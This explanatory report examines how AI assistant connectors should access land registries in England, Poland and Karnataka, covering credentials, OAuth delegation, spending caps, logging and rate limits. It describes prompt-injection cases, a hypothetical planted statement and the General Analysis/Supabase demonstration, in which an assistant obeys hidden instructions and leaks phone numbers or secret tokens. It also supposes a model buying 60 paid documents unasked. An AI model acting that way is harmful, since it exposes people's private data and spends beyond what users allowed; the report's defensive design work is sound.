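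The datasets on company-owned property are free but require a licence. When HM Land Registry removed the charge in November 2017, it said it required registration to guard against fraud and misuse. *Privacy Impact Assessment* (Boswarva, 2017), which calls the datasets "far from open data", quotes Andrew Trigg of the registry, who also wanted to stop users from harming others or breaching their privacy.

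The public generally cannot search for everything a private individual owns, because HM Land Registry treats such searches as personal data, although it does allow searches by company name. Its terms also forbid people to build an index of owners one house at a time, which would cost £4,200 for a village of 600 houses at £7 per title register. The fee acts as a rough limit on bulk searching, but a connector that pays from its own account would remove that limit for its users.

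### A search that costs money

A tool that buys title documents changes nothing in the register, so it could accurately be labelled read-only, but it still spends money. If a buyer asks an assistant which of the 60 flats in a block have mortgages, the model may order all 60 title registers without mentioning the price. The registers cost £420, or £840 with the title plans.

The terms of HM Land Registry's public search service, *Search for land and property information*, remove customers' right to cancel an order because they receive the document immediately. Business customers pay by Direct Debit, and the registry takes the money on the fourth day after an order, according to its *FAQ* for Business Gateway developers. A faulty program could therefore run for days before a charge appeared on a bank statement.

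Several features of the gateway were designed for ordinary office software but would also restrain a model. One is the expected fee, which the connector includes in the order along with an instruction on what to do if the real fee is higher. If that instruction is "do not continue", the registry refuses the order and reports the mismatch. The registry still calculates the real fee itself, which avoids the mistake behind the Telangana fraud.

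The connector can send the owner's name with an order in the same way, and the registry will refuse the order if the name doesn't match the register. The gateway already has the name check suggested earlier for Indian parcels, and here it would catch many cases where the model picked the wrong house.

The connector generates a message ID for each gateway request. If the connection fails and the connector repeats the request with the same ID, the gateway returns the original response, so the retry should not place a second order. If the connector generates a new ID for every tool call, each retry by the model looks like a new purchase. The connector should therefore create the ID once, when the user approves the purchase.

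None of these features limits total spending, but PropertyData, which buys title documents for its customers, does set a limit. The default is £10 plus VAT for subscribers and £7.50 plus VAT during a free trial, according to its *Land Registry documents*. At the registry's price, £10 would cover one document but not two. Buying a document should also have its own tool and a confirmation page that shows the address and the price, like the page suggested earlier for filing a mutation.

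### What the unofficial connectors advertise

Connectors that offer only sale prices need little credential setup. The one by joemclo lists no required settings, and therefore no key. Pipeworx offers another among more than 1,865 data sources, and describes it in Glama's *mcp-landregistry-uk* as independent and unofficial.

Using open data is not always anonymous, however. According to MCPBundles' *HM Land Registry Price Paid*, the data requires no authentication, but adding the connector to Claude still requires an OAuth login. That login is presumably to MCPBundles' own platform. If so, MCPBundles, but not the registry, can tell which user asked about which street.

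MCPBundles' *HM Land Registry Datasets* covers the licensed level. The connector has three tools: one lists the datasets, one describes a dataset and one returns a temporary link for downloading a file. The datasets include company-owned property, boundaries, covenants and leases. MCPBundles calls the access "platform-managed" and tells users they need no API keys or government sign-up. It also states that it is not affiliated with the services it lists unless a page says otherwise.

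People who go directly to HM Land Registry for one of the same datasets, *Overseas companies that own property in England and Wales*, must by contrast create an account, sign in and agree to the licence before they receive an API key. MCPBundles does not explain whose account its connector uses or which licence covers the people who download files through it. It may have agreed terms with the registry, and there seems to be no public claim that it has broken any.

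HM Land Registry's licences differ in what they let a customer pass on. The *Data exploration licence*, which covers only sample boundary data, generally forbids customers to give the data to third parties or sub-license it, and requires them to record which staff had access. The *Commercial licence* for covenant data is an agreement with one named licensee. Some terms allow resale. *Overseas Corporate Ownership*, from the data company GBG, binds GBG's customers to conditions that include a ban on using the data for direct marketing. A person who downloads the data through a chatbot may never see such conditions.

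The download link is a credential too. If it works for anyone who has it, as such links commonly do, anyone who can read the conversation can download the file until the link expires. PropertyData's API keys can be exposed in similar ways. According to the company's *API Documentation*, which it wrote for AI assistants, the API accepts a key in a request header or as a URL parameter called `key`. Web servers often log full URLs, so a key in the URL tends to end up in the logs. If the model writes the URL itself, the key must also be in the model's input, and a prompt injection could make the model reveal it. The connector should add the key after the model has finished writing the request.

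Some platforms hold credentials for many services at once. Glama's *UK Due Diligence* lists 16 read-only tools for companies, charities, property sales and other public records. Glama offers to run such connectors through its gateway, which can store users' tokens and renew them automatically. Storing tokens there is convenient and probably safer than keeping them in a text file on a laptop, but a break-in could expose many customers' access to many services.

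HM Land Registry (2024) warned that people often contact it about documents they bought from resellers they had mistaken for the registry. A chat window that doesn't name the supplier would make this confusion more likely.

### Shared account, borrowed password or delegated token

A connector can reach a restricted portal in three main ways. It can use one account for all users, log in with each user's own password, or get a token from the portal that lets it take certain actions on one user's behalf.

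| | One shared account | The user's own password | A delegated token for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the portal sees | The connector's operator | The user, apparently in person | The user and the connector |
| What the portal can limit | The connector as a whole | The user's whole account | Each user, each connector and each type of request |
| What stopping access does | Cuts off every user | Forces the user to change the password | Cuts off one connector for one user |
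| What a leak exposes | Everything any user could reach | Everything in that user's account, and other sites where the password is the same | The permitted actions, until the token expires |

Giving an assistant the user's password is the easiest arrangement to set up, but it is also the hardest to defend. The registry forbids the public to use automated software agents on its search service. It also forbids account holders to let anyone else log in with their password, and holds them responsible for everything that happens on the account. An assistant is clearly an automated agent, though whether it counts as "anyone else" is debatable.

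HM Land Registry tells business customers not to create shared "generic" accounts, such as one for an "Accounts Team", because people could keep using them after leaving the firm and the firm could not easily tell who had submitted what. Even with personal accounts, people who had changed jobs have ordered services that their former employers paid for, because the firms forgot to delete the accounts. An office that lets ten people work through one account called "AI assistant" should expect the same problems.

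The Business Gateway identifies the firm by its certificate and the person by credentials that the firm's software sends with each request. HM Land Registry's *A Developer Guide to the REST Services* specifies a username and password as those credentials, so the software has to handle each person's password, which gives access to their whole account and does not itself restrict the software to searches.

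The 2020 text of HM Land Registry's *Conditions of use* also allows an "authorised machine" to have its own ID, and it permits automated programs inside a channel or case management system that the registrar has authorised. If staff order services through the firm's connection without personal IDs, the firm must keep full records of the requests for at least seven years and show them to the registrar when asked. The firm also pays for whatever anyone orders through its equipment. The update history of HM Land Registry's *Conditions of use* (2013) attributes the latest amendment to the closure of an old service, so these rules probably still apply.

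HM Land Registry's *Business Gateway connection terms and conditions for cloud providers* covers companies that connect their own customers to the gateway. A company that wanted to give conveyancers a language-model connector could therefore ask the registry for authorization. The conditions predate such products, and it is unclear how the registry would treat a program whose next request depends on a model's output.

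The registry's developer documentation describes certificates, passwords and API keys, but the registry does not seem to offer delegated tokens for individual users. Data Marketplace, a UK government service for sharing data, does issue limited tokens. An application exchanges its own ID and secret for a token with scopes such as "discover" and "publish". The scopes restrict what the application can do, but the token does not show which person is using the application.

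### Citizen A's text and citizen B's assistant

The programmer Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988 with an example from a shared computer. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a system folder that contained the billing file. A user who had no permission to change that file told the compiler to save some output under its name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. Nothing in the request showed whether the compiler was using its own permission or the user's.

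A land assistant can end up in the same position even if its user does nothing wrong. Suppose citizen A is a party to a boundary case, and the invented portal lets parties add written statements. Citizen B, who owns the neighbouring plot, asks an assistant to summarize the case. B is allowed to open only cases about his own land, but the assistant's shared account can open every case in the district.

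A's statement contains a sentence telling any AI system to collect the telephone numbers of all applicants in the village and add them to the notes on this case. The model follows this instruction. The portal accepts each request because the shared account has the necessary rights, and A later reads the numbers in the case notes. Neither A nor B could have opened the files containing those numbers, and the portal's log records only the connector's activity.

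If the assistant had used a token with B's rights, the portal would not have returned strangers' telephone numbers. A might still have obtained B's own number, because B's token gives access to B's file. Preventing that requires removing the means of sending data to A, here the ability to write notes. A connector for the English registry would need the same care, because API Evangelist lists gateway functions for attaching messages and documents.

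In 2025 the security firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack of this kind on a test system built with Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. The researchers posed as a customer and filed a support ticket with instructions for an AI assistant. When a developer asked a coding assistant to review the open tickets, the assistant read the instructions, copied secret tokens from another table and posted them in the ticket, where the customer could see them. The database had rules restricting which rows each customer could read, but the assistant connected through an administrative role that was exempt from them.

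The developer in the Supabase demonstration was entitled to read the whole database, so a credential with all of the developer's rights would not have stopped the attack. A read-only connection would have prevented the assistant from posting the tokens in the ticket. Per-user credentials protect the public's data well when the user is an ordinary citizen, but land registry clerks, like that developer, have wide rights. A clerk's assistant therefore also needs narrower access than the clerk has, for example read access to only the case on the screen.

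### How delegation works

OWASP recommends that a tool act on other systems in the context of the specific user, with the minimum privileges necessary. OAuth provides the mechanisms for this. The steps below assume that the land portal supports OAuth and that B is the user.

1. B's chat application opens the portal's own login page in a browser. B logs in there, so neither the application nor the model receives the password. The page names the application and lists what it wants to do, and B agrees or refuses.
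2. The application requests only the scope `records.search`. Buying documents is a separate scope, which B can grant later if it is needed.
3. The login server issues a token that is valid only at the connector. An OAuth standard from 2020, on resource indicators, lets the application specify where it will use the token. MCP's authorization rules require applications to do so, and require connectors to reject tokens issued for anyone else.
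4. The connector needs a different token for the portal. It sends B's token and its own credentials to the login server and receives a new token in exchange.
5. The new token expires after ten minutes. If B is still asking questions by then, the connector obtains another.
6. B can open a page on the portal, see which applications have access and withdraw it from any of them.
7. The portal records each request under both names, B's and the connector's.

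After the exchange in step 4, the contents of the token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "land-registry-login",
  "sub": "citizen-B",
  "aud": "land-records",
  "scope": "records.search",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367800,
  "act": { "sub": "land-connector" }
}
```

The login server (`iss`) signs the token so that nobody can alter it undetected. The subject (`sub`) is the person whose rights apply, and the audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token. The two times are in seconds and are 600 apart. The `act` field, from OAuth's 2020 standard on token exchange, identifies who is acting for the subject. If several programs act in turn, the token can also list the earlier ones, but the portal must ignore them when making its decision.

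MCP forbids connectors to forward B's original token to the portal, although this would be simpler than exchanging it. If the portal accepted forwarded tokens, it could not distinguish the connector from B's chat application, and a token stolen from one service would also work at the other. MCP requires a separate token for the portal but does not prescribe how the connector gets it. Token exchange is suitable when the same login server covers both services. If a private company runs the connector and the state runs the portal, B may have to give consent twice, once for each.

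Withdrawing access takes effect less quickly than the page in step 6 suggests, because many services check a token's signature and expiry time without checking with the login server whether the user has withdrawn consent. Such a portal would accept B's token for up to ten minutes after B withdrew consent. Checking with the login server on every request closes that gap, but it adds a delay and makes the portal depend on that server. The ten-minute gap seems acceptable for searches, but the portal should check with the login server for a purchase or an application.

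The OAuth standards were not written for language models. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. NIST asked for comments on how to identify agents, delegate authority to them and track their actions, which suggests that organizations have not yet agreed on a common practice.

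### What to write in the log

A useful log entry for B's question would give the time, B's identity, the connector, the tool, the village code and survey number, and whether the portal returned a record. Because the entry identifies both B and the connector, the registry can distinguish a person who misuses many assistants from an assistant that misbehaves for many people, and block one without affecting the other. The log still won't show whether B wanted the search or a sentence in A's statement prompted it. An investigator would need the chat application's records of what the model had just read to determine that.

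The log should leave out the contents of the record. Glama's gateway offers to log every call "with complete inputs and outputs", which helps a developer find mistakes, but with title documents such a log would gradually become a second copy of the register, including names and mortgages, on a private company's computers. Logging only the request is usually enough, because the registry can look up what the record contained.

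Someone also has to read the logs. The registry gives its business customers a report of the services their staff requested in the past seven days. A manager can spot an unusual order in that report if the name beside it belongs to only one person.

### When a shared account is good enough

For open data, per-user credentials would add work and collect information that nobody needs. The state has no good reason to record who looked up the sale price of a house. The sale-price data contains no private records, so a connector cannot be tricked into fetching them for someone without permission (the "confused deputy" problem), and the free-query tools on this data can run without any key.

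Identity checks reduce privacy. The registry holds only an IP address for someone who uses its search service without an account. It collects account holders' names, email addresses and postal addresses, and may monitor all their activity. A log of title searches can reveal that a tenant is investigating a landlord, or that someone is looking for a former partner. A registry wants to detect some of these searches, but most searches are innocent. A state can still require every reader to log in, as Poland plans to.

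When users share one account, the connector's operator can learn who made each search, even though the registry can't. Sharing therefore improves users' privacy only if the operator deletes its records quickly or never asks who they are. One heavy user can also use up the allowance meant for everybody, so the operator needs its own way of telling users apart, even if that is only a temporary number for each session.

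It is harder to decide whose credentials to use for the free datasets on company-owned property. They leave out private individuals, which weakens the argument for identifying every reader, but the registry still wants to know who downloads them and to bind those people to a licence. An operator could use a single account for these files if the registry agreed. It would show each user the licence before their first download, as a reseller does, and record who accepted it. The registry could then ask the operator for a name when it suspected misuse, without holding every user's name itself.

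## Poland's plan to require login for its land register

Poland lets anyone read its land register anonymously. Each property's entry has its own number, and anyone who types that number into the Ministry of Justice's website can read the owners' names, PESEL (national identity) numbers and parents' names. An entry may also disclose a mortgage, a marital property agreement or a bailiff's attempt to collect a debt, according to the national council of attorneys-at-law (Krajowa Rada Radców Prawnych) in its *Opinia dotycząca projektu ustawy o zmianie ustawy o księgach wieczystych i hipotece* (2025).

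Companies copy entries in bulk and sell access to them, so the ministry wants readers to prove who they are. The Polish documents are direct evidence of how a land portal deals with bulk copying. They don't cover AI assistants, so what the plan would mean for one has to be inferred.

### What a register number opens

The public can search the official website only by number. Ministerstwo Sprawiedliwości (2026), the justice ministry, argued in a letter of 9 April 2026 that this ties access to a particular property, because nobody can search by person. It acknowledged in the same letter that commercial sites do offer such searches. The number-only limit therefore stops protecting people once someone copies the register.

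Register numbers are also not very secret. Each contains a court department's code and a number from that department's list, so a program can presumably try them in order, as with Karnataka's deed numbers. In January 2025 Poland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that a register number is itself personal data. The Polish Ombudsman explains that anyone with the number can easily find the owner's name and PESEL and learn something about their wealth (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2026).

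Some bodies with public duties may search by owner if the minister consents. Under the regulation *Rozporządzenie w sprawie Centralnej Informacji Ksiąg Wieczystych* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), the person searching must log in and give either a case number or a detailed reason. Poland therefore already separates lookups by property from searches by name, and a connector could do the same with two tools.

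Some lawyers would open the register further. Rafał Dębowski, an advocate quoted in Gazeta Prawna's *Sejm pracuje nad zmianami w księgach wieczystych*, argues that creditors could collect debts more effectively if they could search for a debtor's properties by PESEL. He sees no danger in strangers knowing that someone owns three or four properties. He may be right about that, but strangers can also see the owner's PESEL and details of the owner's debts in a Polish entry.

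### From a warning in 2010 to a draft law

In 2010, before the register was openly available online, the president of the data-protection authority warned the ministry that companies would use machines to search it continuously and would combine the results with other data on systems outside Polish jurisdiction. In October 2024, Wróblewski (2024), the authority's president, reminded the ministry of this warning and wrote that the risks had fully materialized. He supported compulsory login because it would make robots harder to use and help the ministry account for how it protects the data.

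The ministry's draft law, known as UD310, its number in the government's work programme, would require people to prove their identity before reading an entry. Those who don't want to do this online could go to a court office, where a clerk would check an identity document and enter their details into the system. The ministry would keep a record of readers. Courts and prosecutors could ask who had looked up a particular entry, and the police or "another authorised body" could do the same in urgent cases.

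While the ministry was still working on the draft, the minister issued a new regulation on 24 March 2026. It states that reading an entry requires no login. It also lets the office that runs the service cap the number of requests from one network location, or lengthen the minimum wait before an entry opens. The consolidated text in Dziennik Ustaw's *Rozporządzenie w sprawie Centralnej Informacji Ksiąg Wieczystych* (2024) shows that both rules were already in the 2013 regulation.

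In its April letter, the ministry wrote that companies were still selling register data despite such limits, and concluded that the limits were not enough. The continued sales don't prove this, because a company that copied the register years ago can go on selling its copy even if the limits now stop all new copying. The ministry could test whether copying continues by checking the sellers' databases for recent mortgages, but it has not published such a check. Myrcha (2026), a state secretary at the ministry, told parliament in May that it had no data on the scale of the copying or the number of foreign sellers. He said the defences already in use include blocking automated traffic, limiting requests and analysing unusual behaviour. The case for login may still be good, but it depends on reasoning about how robots work, because nobody has published measurements.

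The login requirement does not appear to be law yet. In May 2026 Myrcha described the draft as still in consultation, and there seems to be no public report of it moving beyond that stage. Dziennik Ustaw's *Obwieszczenie w sprawie ogłoszenia jednolitego tekstu ustawy o księgach wieczystych i hipotece* (2026), which covers the law as it stood on 21 July, does not list the requirement among the amendments. Dziennik Ustaw's *Rozporządzenie w sprawie zakładania i prowadzenia ksiąg wieczystych w systemie teleinformatycznym* (2026), a notice of 15 October, cites that version of the law and mentions no later change.

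### Thousands of lookups from one login

Limiting requests by IP address works poorly for both bots and AI assistants. A company that wants to copy the register can rent many addresses and stay under the limit at each. An AI assistant's connector may send thousands of citizens' questions from a few servers, and the portal might block those servers even though the use is legitimate. With a login, the portal could count each person's requests regardless of the address they came from.

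The ministry plans to require login only once per session, after which people would use the register as they do now. It says this would limit the intrusion into their privacy. Neither its April letter nor Myrcha's answer mentions a cap on how many entries one person may open.

If a session lasted eight hours and a program opened an entry every five seconds, one login would allow 5,760 lookups (28,800 seconds ÷ 5). These figures are invented, since the ministry has not announced a session length. At that rate, the program would finish a village of 600 parcels in 50 minutes, and ten people who lent their logins to a data seller could supply 57,600 entries a day.

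Myrcha told parliament that login would make "anonymous, mass" downloading impossible. The plan would end the anonymity, but someone would have to examine the record of readers and act on it to end the mass downloading. Login could still help considerably. Many of the sellers operate through companies registered in distant countries, according to Gazeta Prawna's *Każde przeglądanie ksiąg wieczystych będzie wymagać logowania*, and Polish authorities may struggle to reach them. A person in Poland who lends out a login is much easier to find, and fewer people would lend one if they expected the police to come to them.

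Official extracts may also offer a way around the login. Since 31 March 2026 people have been able to order them with or without logging in, according to gov.pl's *Modernizacja podsystemu Centralnej Informacji Ksiąg Wieczystych*. Each extract has an identifier for checking that it is genuine. For 24 months, anyone with the identifier can check the extract, and then read the entry itself, without logging in. The fee and the identification of the payer make ordering extracts an unattractive way to copy a whole register. But an assistant that stores its users' extracts would also be storing identifiers that give access to those entries, so it should treat the identifiers as credentials.

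### Staff who would have to use their private identities

Many objections came from organizations whose staff read the register at work. Gazeta Prawna reports that Lewiatan, an employers' confederation, did not want employees to use their own PESEL or electronic identity card for work. A former employee would still have the employer's search history in a private profile. The national association of cooperative banks objected that banks must check entries regularly, and often in bulk, to confirm that a mortgage is in place.

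The Ombudsman's office had the same difficulty. It receives 20,000 to 30,000 new requests for help a year. About 15 per cent concern civil law, and staff often have to check an entry to deal with them. The Ombudsman asked for institutional accounts, and the ministry replied that it would provide them and that employees logged in to one would not have to identify themselves as private individuals.

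This solves the employees' problem but may recreate the shared account, because companies can open accounts too. A firm that runs a land assistant might open one and send all its customers' lookups through it. This might not break any rule, since the ministry's letter describes institutional accounts only in terms of employees.

The March regulation contains a better example. Some of the bodies allowed to search by owner can connect their own computer systems to the register. To get consent, such a body must declare that its system can identify who obtained data, what they obtained and when. It must also declare that it has safeguards against using the data for other purposes. The rule covers only these bodies, but a registry could ask the same of any company that connects a language model.

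### Who keeps the record of readers, and for how long

The draft would have the ministry keep data on the register's users for five years, because prosecutors have that long to bring charges for unlawful processing of personal data. Krajowa Rada Radców Prawnych supports login but considers five years disproportionate, because it means keeping data on everyone in case a suspicion arises later. It argues that the data is kept to detect bulk downloading, so the ministry can analyse recent activity, report suspects to prosecutors and keep the data for only six months. Wróblewski had already questioned the five-year period in 2024.

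Keeping search records for six months should be enough to catch a robot that opens thousands of entries in a day, but it is less suitable for harm that begins with a single lookup. If someone finds a former partner's new home in the register and goes there eight months later, the record of the search will be gone. But keeping everyone's searches for five years to cover such cases would create a detailed history of which homes people thought of buying and whose debts they looked into. The ministry could delete ordinary records after six months and keep only those connected with a complaint or an investigation.

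A six-month limit on how long the ministry keeps records would do little to protect the privacy of people who use an AI assistant if the AI company kept their questions for longer.

The draft also leaves unclear who could see the official record. The drafters' explanation lists the anti-corruption bureau, the internal security agency, the border guard, the tax administration and the military police as examples of "another authorised body". The attorneys want a closed list and a rule that each request must be necessary for the body's duties. Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2025) welcomed the draft in principle but made a similar criticism. According to the Ombudsman, the drafters meant only bodies that investigate data-protection violations or related crimes but did not write this into the law.

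In the same letter, the Ombudsman asks whether owners could find out who had read their entries. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to learn who has received their personal data, and the Ombudsman notes that Polish law already provides for this with the PESEL register. An owner who saw an unfamiliar name might discover a fraudster preparing a false sale, but a landlord could also learn that a tenant had checked the mortgage. The Ombudsman says that if the drafters want to exclude this right, they should do so explicitly and justify it.

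### Hiding the identity number instead

By March 2026 the Ombudsman was asking whether login was the best solution. The alternative in his office's letter would hide PESEL numbers and mortgage details from everyone except courts, notaries, bailiffs and similar bodies. Register numbers could then be public, because knowing one would reveal much less. His office argues that this would put the bulk sellers out of business, and that the state would not have to create a large new collection of data about the register's readers.

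The ministry replied that PESEL numbers identify owners unambiguously and that nothing else offers the same certainty. Removing them would require a major change to the register and might make property sales less secure. The ministry has nevertheless asked a research institute, the Instytut Wymiaru Sprawiedliwości, to analyze the question further.

The ministry is right that a buyer needs to distinguish two people with the same name. But the portal could allow this without publishing PESEL numbers, by only confirming one that the buyer types in, like the name check suggested for Indian parcels. Hiding mortgage details is harder to defend, because a buyer who had to get them from a notary would learn them later, and perhaps only after paying for advice.

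Neither proposal recovers the data that companies have already copied. Hiding PESEL numbers could even make the old copies more valuable, since they would contain numbers the register no longer shows. Hiding them would still protect people who buy property from now on, including against a patient person with a valid login, whom a login requirement would not stop.

A connector doesn't have to wait for a new law before it discards the PESEL numbers and the parents' names.

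### Czech and Austrian alternatives

The Czech Republic tried a lighter measure first. After heavy robot traffic on its cadastre in 2021, it added a CAPTCHA, which let people continue to read anonymously. A CAPTCHA collects far less data about readers than a login does, but it also blocks an assistant looking up one parcel for an honest user, unless the user completes the test or the model passes it. If models can pass the test, it will also let through the robots it was meant to stop.

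A Czech draft of October 2025 would go further than the Polish one by requiring a reason as well as proof of identity. Poland already asks for a reason when authorised bodies search by owner, but those searches are done by trained staff who usually have a case file. An AI assistant would probably fill in the reason itself, and it can write "considering a purchase" as easily for a stalker as for a buyer. The user should therefore have to state the reason personally. A portal can seldom check the reason, so it is mainly useful as evidence if the user turns out to have lied.

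Austria's free public service shows that a state can offer some land information without charging for each lookup. But a free service has no fee to discourage bulk copying, as England's £7 charge does, so its safety depends more on which fields it returns and how quickly it answers.

### An assistant in a citizen's session

None of the Polish texts addresses software that acts for an identified person. The ministry's stated aim is to stop unauthorized mass collection, particularly with automated tools. An assistant that opens one entry for a logged-in citizen is an automated tool, but it does not collect in bulk, so its use seems consistent with the draft's purpose. The portal's existing defences against robots might block it anyway.

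The assistant probably couldn't have an account of its own. The rules on accounts in the courts' computer system, in Dziennik Ustaw's *Rozporządzenie w sprawie konta w systemie teleinformatycznym obsługującym postępowanie sądowe* (2026), define a user as a natural person. If similar rules apply to reading the register, the assistant would have to rely on the citizen's login in one of these ways:

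- *The citizen opens the entry and gives the text to the assistant.* The program never touches the session, so it cannot open anything else. The drawback is that the AI company receives the whole entry, including the PESEL numbers.
- *The assistant controls a browser in which the citizen has logged in.* This is more convenient, but the login would cover every entry the assistant opened until the session ended. A web page with hidden instructions could send it to other people's entries.
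- *A connector keeps the session on a company's server.* The company could filter out the PESEL numbers before the model saw them. But it would also hold live sessions for many citizens, and a thief who stole them could read the register under all their names.

A delegated token of the kind described for the English registry would be safer, but the ministry has not publicly proposed one.

Without such a token, the official record would attribute everything the assistant did to the citizen. Suppose a user asks about one flat and the model copies a digit of the register number wrongly. The portal may open a stranger's entry, and if the model then tries neighbouring numbers, the record will show the citizen reading about a whole building, which a prosecutor could reasonably question. The chat application can prevent much of this by simply checking that the register number appears in the user's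 own message before allowing a lookup.

Rzeczpospolita's *Ministerstwo Sprawiedliwości szykuje duże zmiany w księgach wieczystych* (2026) reported in September that a separate bill would let anyone with an account in the courts' computer system apply online for a change to the register. At present only a few groups can do so, mainly notaries, bailiffs and heads of tax offices. Gazeta Prawna's *Ważne zmiany w księgach wieczystych* identifies the bill as UD407 and reports that each application would need an electronic signature. An assistant in a user's open session might therefore prepare an application, but if it had no access to the means of signing, it could not submit the application without the user's signature.

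The ministry plans to let individuals log in to read the register either through an account on the court registers portal or through the national electronic identification system, without an account. It is not clear whether the same portal account would also be used for filing. Logging in through the identification system would presumably open a read-only session, which makes it the better choice for someone who wants an assistant only to look up an entry.

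## The flood of searches on Karnataka's Kaveri portal: setting rate limits

Karnataka's registration portal, Kaveri 2.0, already required people to log in before searching, as Poland plans to do, although an email account was apparently enough. In January 2025, the portal received about 620,000 requests in two hours from users whom the state called malicious. In early February, property registrations nearly stopped. This shows directly how a flood of requests can affect a land portal. It applies to language models only by analogy, since nobody has shown that one took part, but a connector that keeps repeating failed searches could overload a portal unintentionally.

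### What happened in January and February 2025

South First (2025) reported that the Kaveri portal's problems began with encumbrance certificates and spread to all 252 registration offices. People could not log in, upload documents or record their photographs and fingerprints. Lalitha (2025) reported in *Govt suspects foul play in Kaveri portal glitch* that the public could not obtain encumbrance certificates for a fortnight.

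The Hindu's *Motivated DDoS attack on Kaveri 2.0 disrupting registrations* (2025) quotes the revenue minister, Krishna Byre Gowda, as saying that the disruptions began on 13 January and that the problems changed every day as engineers fixed them. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack uses many computers or accounts to send a service more requests than it can handle.

The revenue department published these figures, which South First reproduces:

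| Day | Registrations | Encumbrance certificates signed |
|---|---|---|
| Average for December 2024 | 7,721 | Not given |
| 1 February 2025 | 556 | 1,649 |
| 3 February | 5,243 | 3,525 |
| 4 February | 1,657 | 7,327 |
| 5 February, by 4 p.m. | 7,225 | Not given |

On 1 February, registrations were at 7 per cent of the December average. On 4 February they fell by two-thirds from the day before, while the number of certificates more than doubled. A flood of certificate searches alone does not easily explain that day's figures. A senior official told The Hindu that the attackers were also exploiting other weaknesses in the system, so limits on searches might have prevented only part of the disruption.

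### The accounts, the addresses and the claim about AI

On 7 February the head of the registration department, K A Dayananda, filed a police complaint that described two episodes. In December 2024, someone used automated tools to create fake accounts and push entries into the database. The state's Centre for Smart Governance traced this to 62 email accounts and 14 network addresses. In January 2025, searches for encumbrance certificates rose to eight times their usual volume. At one point the portal received 620,000 requests in two hours. The users were searching for random keywords.

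News reports soon merged the two episodes. Public TV English's *Revenue department files complaint with cybercrime police over DDoS attack* describes the 620,000 as registration requests made with fake IDs. CyberMaterial adds that the attackers tried to extract sensitive data, but the quoted parts of the complaint do not mention this. Searching random keywords would be a poor way to copy a register, because most searches would find nothing.

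The rate in January was about 86 requests a second (620,000 ÷ 7,200). If all the requests had come through the accounts and addresses from December, each account would have sent 10,000 and each address about 44,000. But the complaint does not identify who sent the January requests. The official quoted in The Hindu said that bots were searching "through customer logins in lakhs" (a lakh is 100,000), which could mean hundreds of thousands of searches or hundreds of thousands of logins. The difference matters for rate limits because with 100,000 logins, each would have needed to send only about six requests in two hours, as an ordinary house buyer might.

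The claim that the attackers used AI has no traceable source. Civilsdaily's *Struggling with poor cyber security*, a summary for people studying for India's civil-service exams, blames "AI-powered bots" without citing one. The complaint mentions only "automated tools or bots", and a short script with a list of words could have made the searches.

It is also unclear how much of the disruption was deliberate. On 5 February the revenue department stated that a DDoS attack had hit the portal, but three days later the minister said the police would investigate whether there had been an intentional attack. The state brought in experts from the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore to fix vulnerabilities, according to The Hindu's *Kaveri 2.0 resumes registration activity after DDoS attack* (2025). Deccan Herald's *Kaveri 2.0 system* (2025) reports that they would also look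 for flaws in the state's other software. Neither their findings nor the result of the police inquiry seems to be public. Kaveri can also fail without an attack. The Siasat Daily's *Kaveri 2.0 glitch disrupts property registration across GBA* attributes another disruption, in the Bengaluru area, to software faults.

### The token bucket and the sliding window

A rate limit has to let someone look up five parcels in quick succession but stop a program from doing so all day. A common method is the token bucket. Each user has a bucket that holds up to *B* tokens and refills at a rate of *r* tokens a minute. A request uses one token, and the portal refuses a request when the bucket is empty. In *t* minutes, a user can therefore make at most

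*B* + *r* × *t*

requests: the tokens in a full bucket plus those added since.

With *B* = 10 and *r* = 6 a minute, a user can make ten requests at once and then one every ten seconds, or at most 10 + 6 × 120 = 730 requests in two hours. The 62 accounts together could have made at most 45,260, or about 7 per cent of the January flood.

A sliding window counts the user's requests in the last minute and refuses a new one if the count has reached the limit. It is stricter than restarting the count at the beginning of each minute. If the limit is six and the count restarts at 10:01, a program can send six requests at 10:00:59 and six more a second later. With a sliding window, the second six would have to wait until almost 10:02.

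HM Land Registry publishes the limits for some of its programming interfaces in *REST Rate Limiting*. It calls its method a sliding window but describes an initial burst of requests that the system slowly replenishes, which sounds more like a token bucket. The names of some older response headers, such as `x-rate-limit-burst-capacity` and `x-rate-limit-requested-tokens`, also suggest a token bucket. The exact method matters less to a connector's developer than the information in the reply. When a program exceeds the limit, the registry returns code 429, "Too Many Requests". The headers give the limit, the number of requests remaining, the seconds until the full allowance is back, and the seconds to wait before trying again.

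By default, an account can request the names of registered owners six times a minute. A business unit, such as a firm's office, can make 150 requests a minute to check which documents are available, and another 150 for estimated completion dates. The registry does not explain why the limit on names is so much lower. The lower limit would slow down anyone copying owners' names, but a program could still cover a village of 600 houses in 100 minutes. A limit per minute protects the servers, but the registry would also need a daily or monthly limit to slow copying further.

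### When one request costs more than another

A rate limit that counts requests treats a quick lookup and a search through thirty years of transactions as equal, though they can take very different amounts of time. *Estonia's land register answers around 1.06 million requests per day*, a page by the software company Nortal, reports that one notarial service takes about 16.2 seconds on average because it checks and locks records in several registers.

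The average number of requests in progress equals the number that arrive each second multiplied by the average time each takes in seconds. If ten requests arrive each second and each lookup takes 0.2 seconds, about two are in progress at any moment. If each takes 16.2 seconds, about 162 are in progress. This helps explain how a portal can fail suddenly. As more searches compete for the same database, each takes longer, so even more are in progress when the next one arrives.

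A portal can deduct several tokens from a user's allowance for a search that puts a heavy load on the database, and limit how many searches each user may have running at once. It can also refuse badly formed searches before they reach the database. A tool that accepts only a village code and a survey number would reject most random keywords with almost no computation. This check would not work for Kaveri's name search, because nearly any word could be somebody's name.

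### New accounts, new buckets

A per-user limit works only if new accounts are hard to create. If each account can send 730 requests in two hours, an attacker would need 850 accounts to send 620,000 in that time. With 62,000 accounts, the attacker could send them all using the ten tokens in each new bucket, without waiting for a refill. Lowering the limit would inconvenience honest users more than someone who can create accounts automatically.

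The portal can limit new accounts to one or two tokens at first and raise the limit after a few days of normal use. This makes new accounts less useful, but it also penalizes the many people who use a land portal once in ten years, on the day they need it. Verifying a phone number or an identity document makes accounts harder to create, but it excludes some people and requires the portal to store that information about its users.

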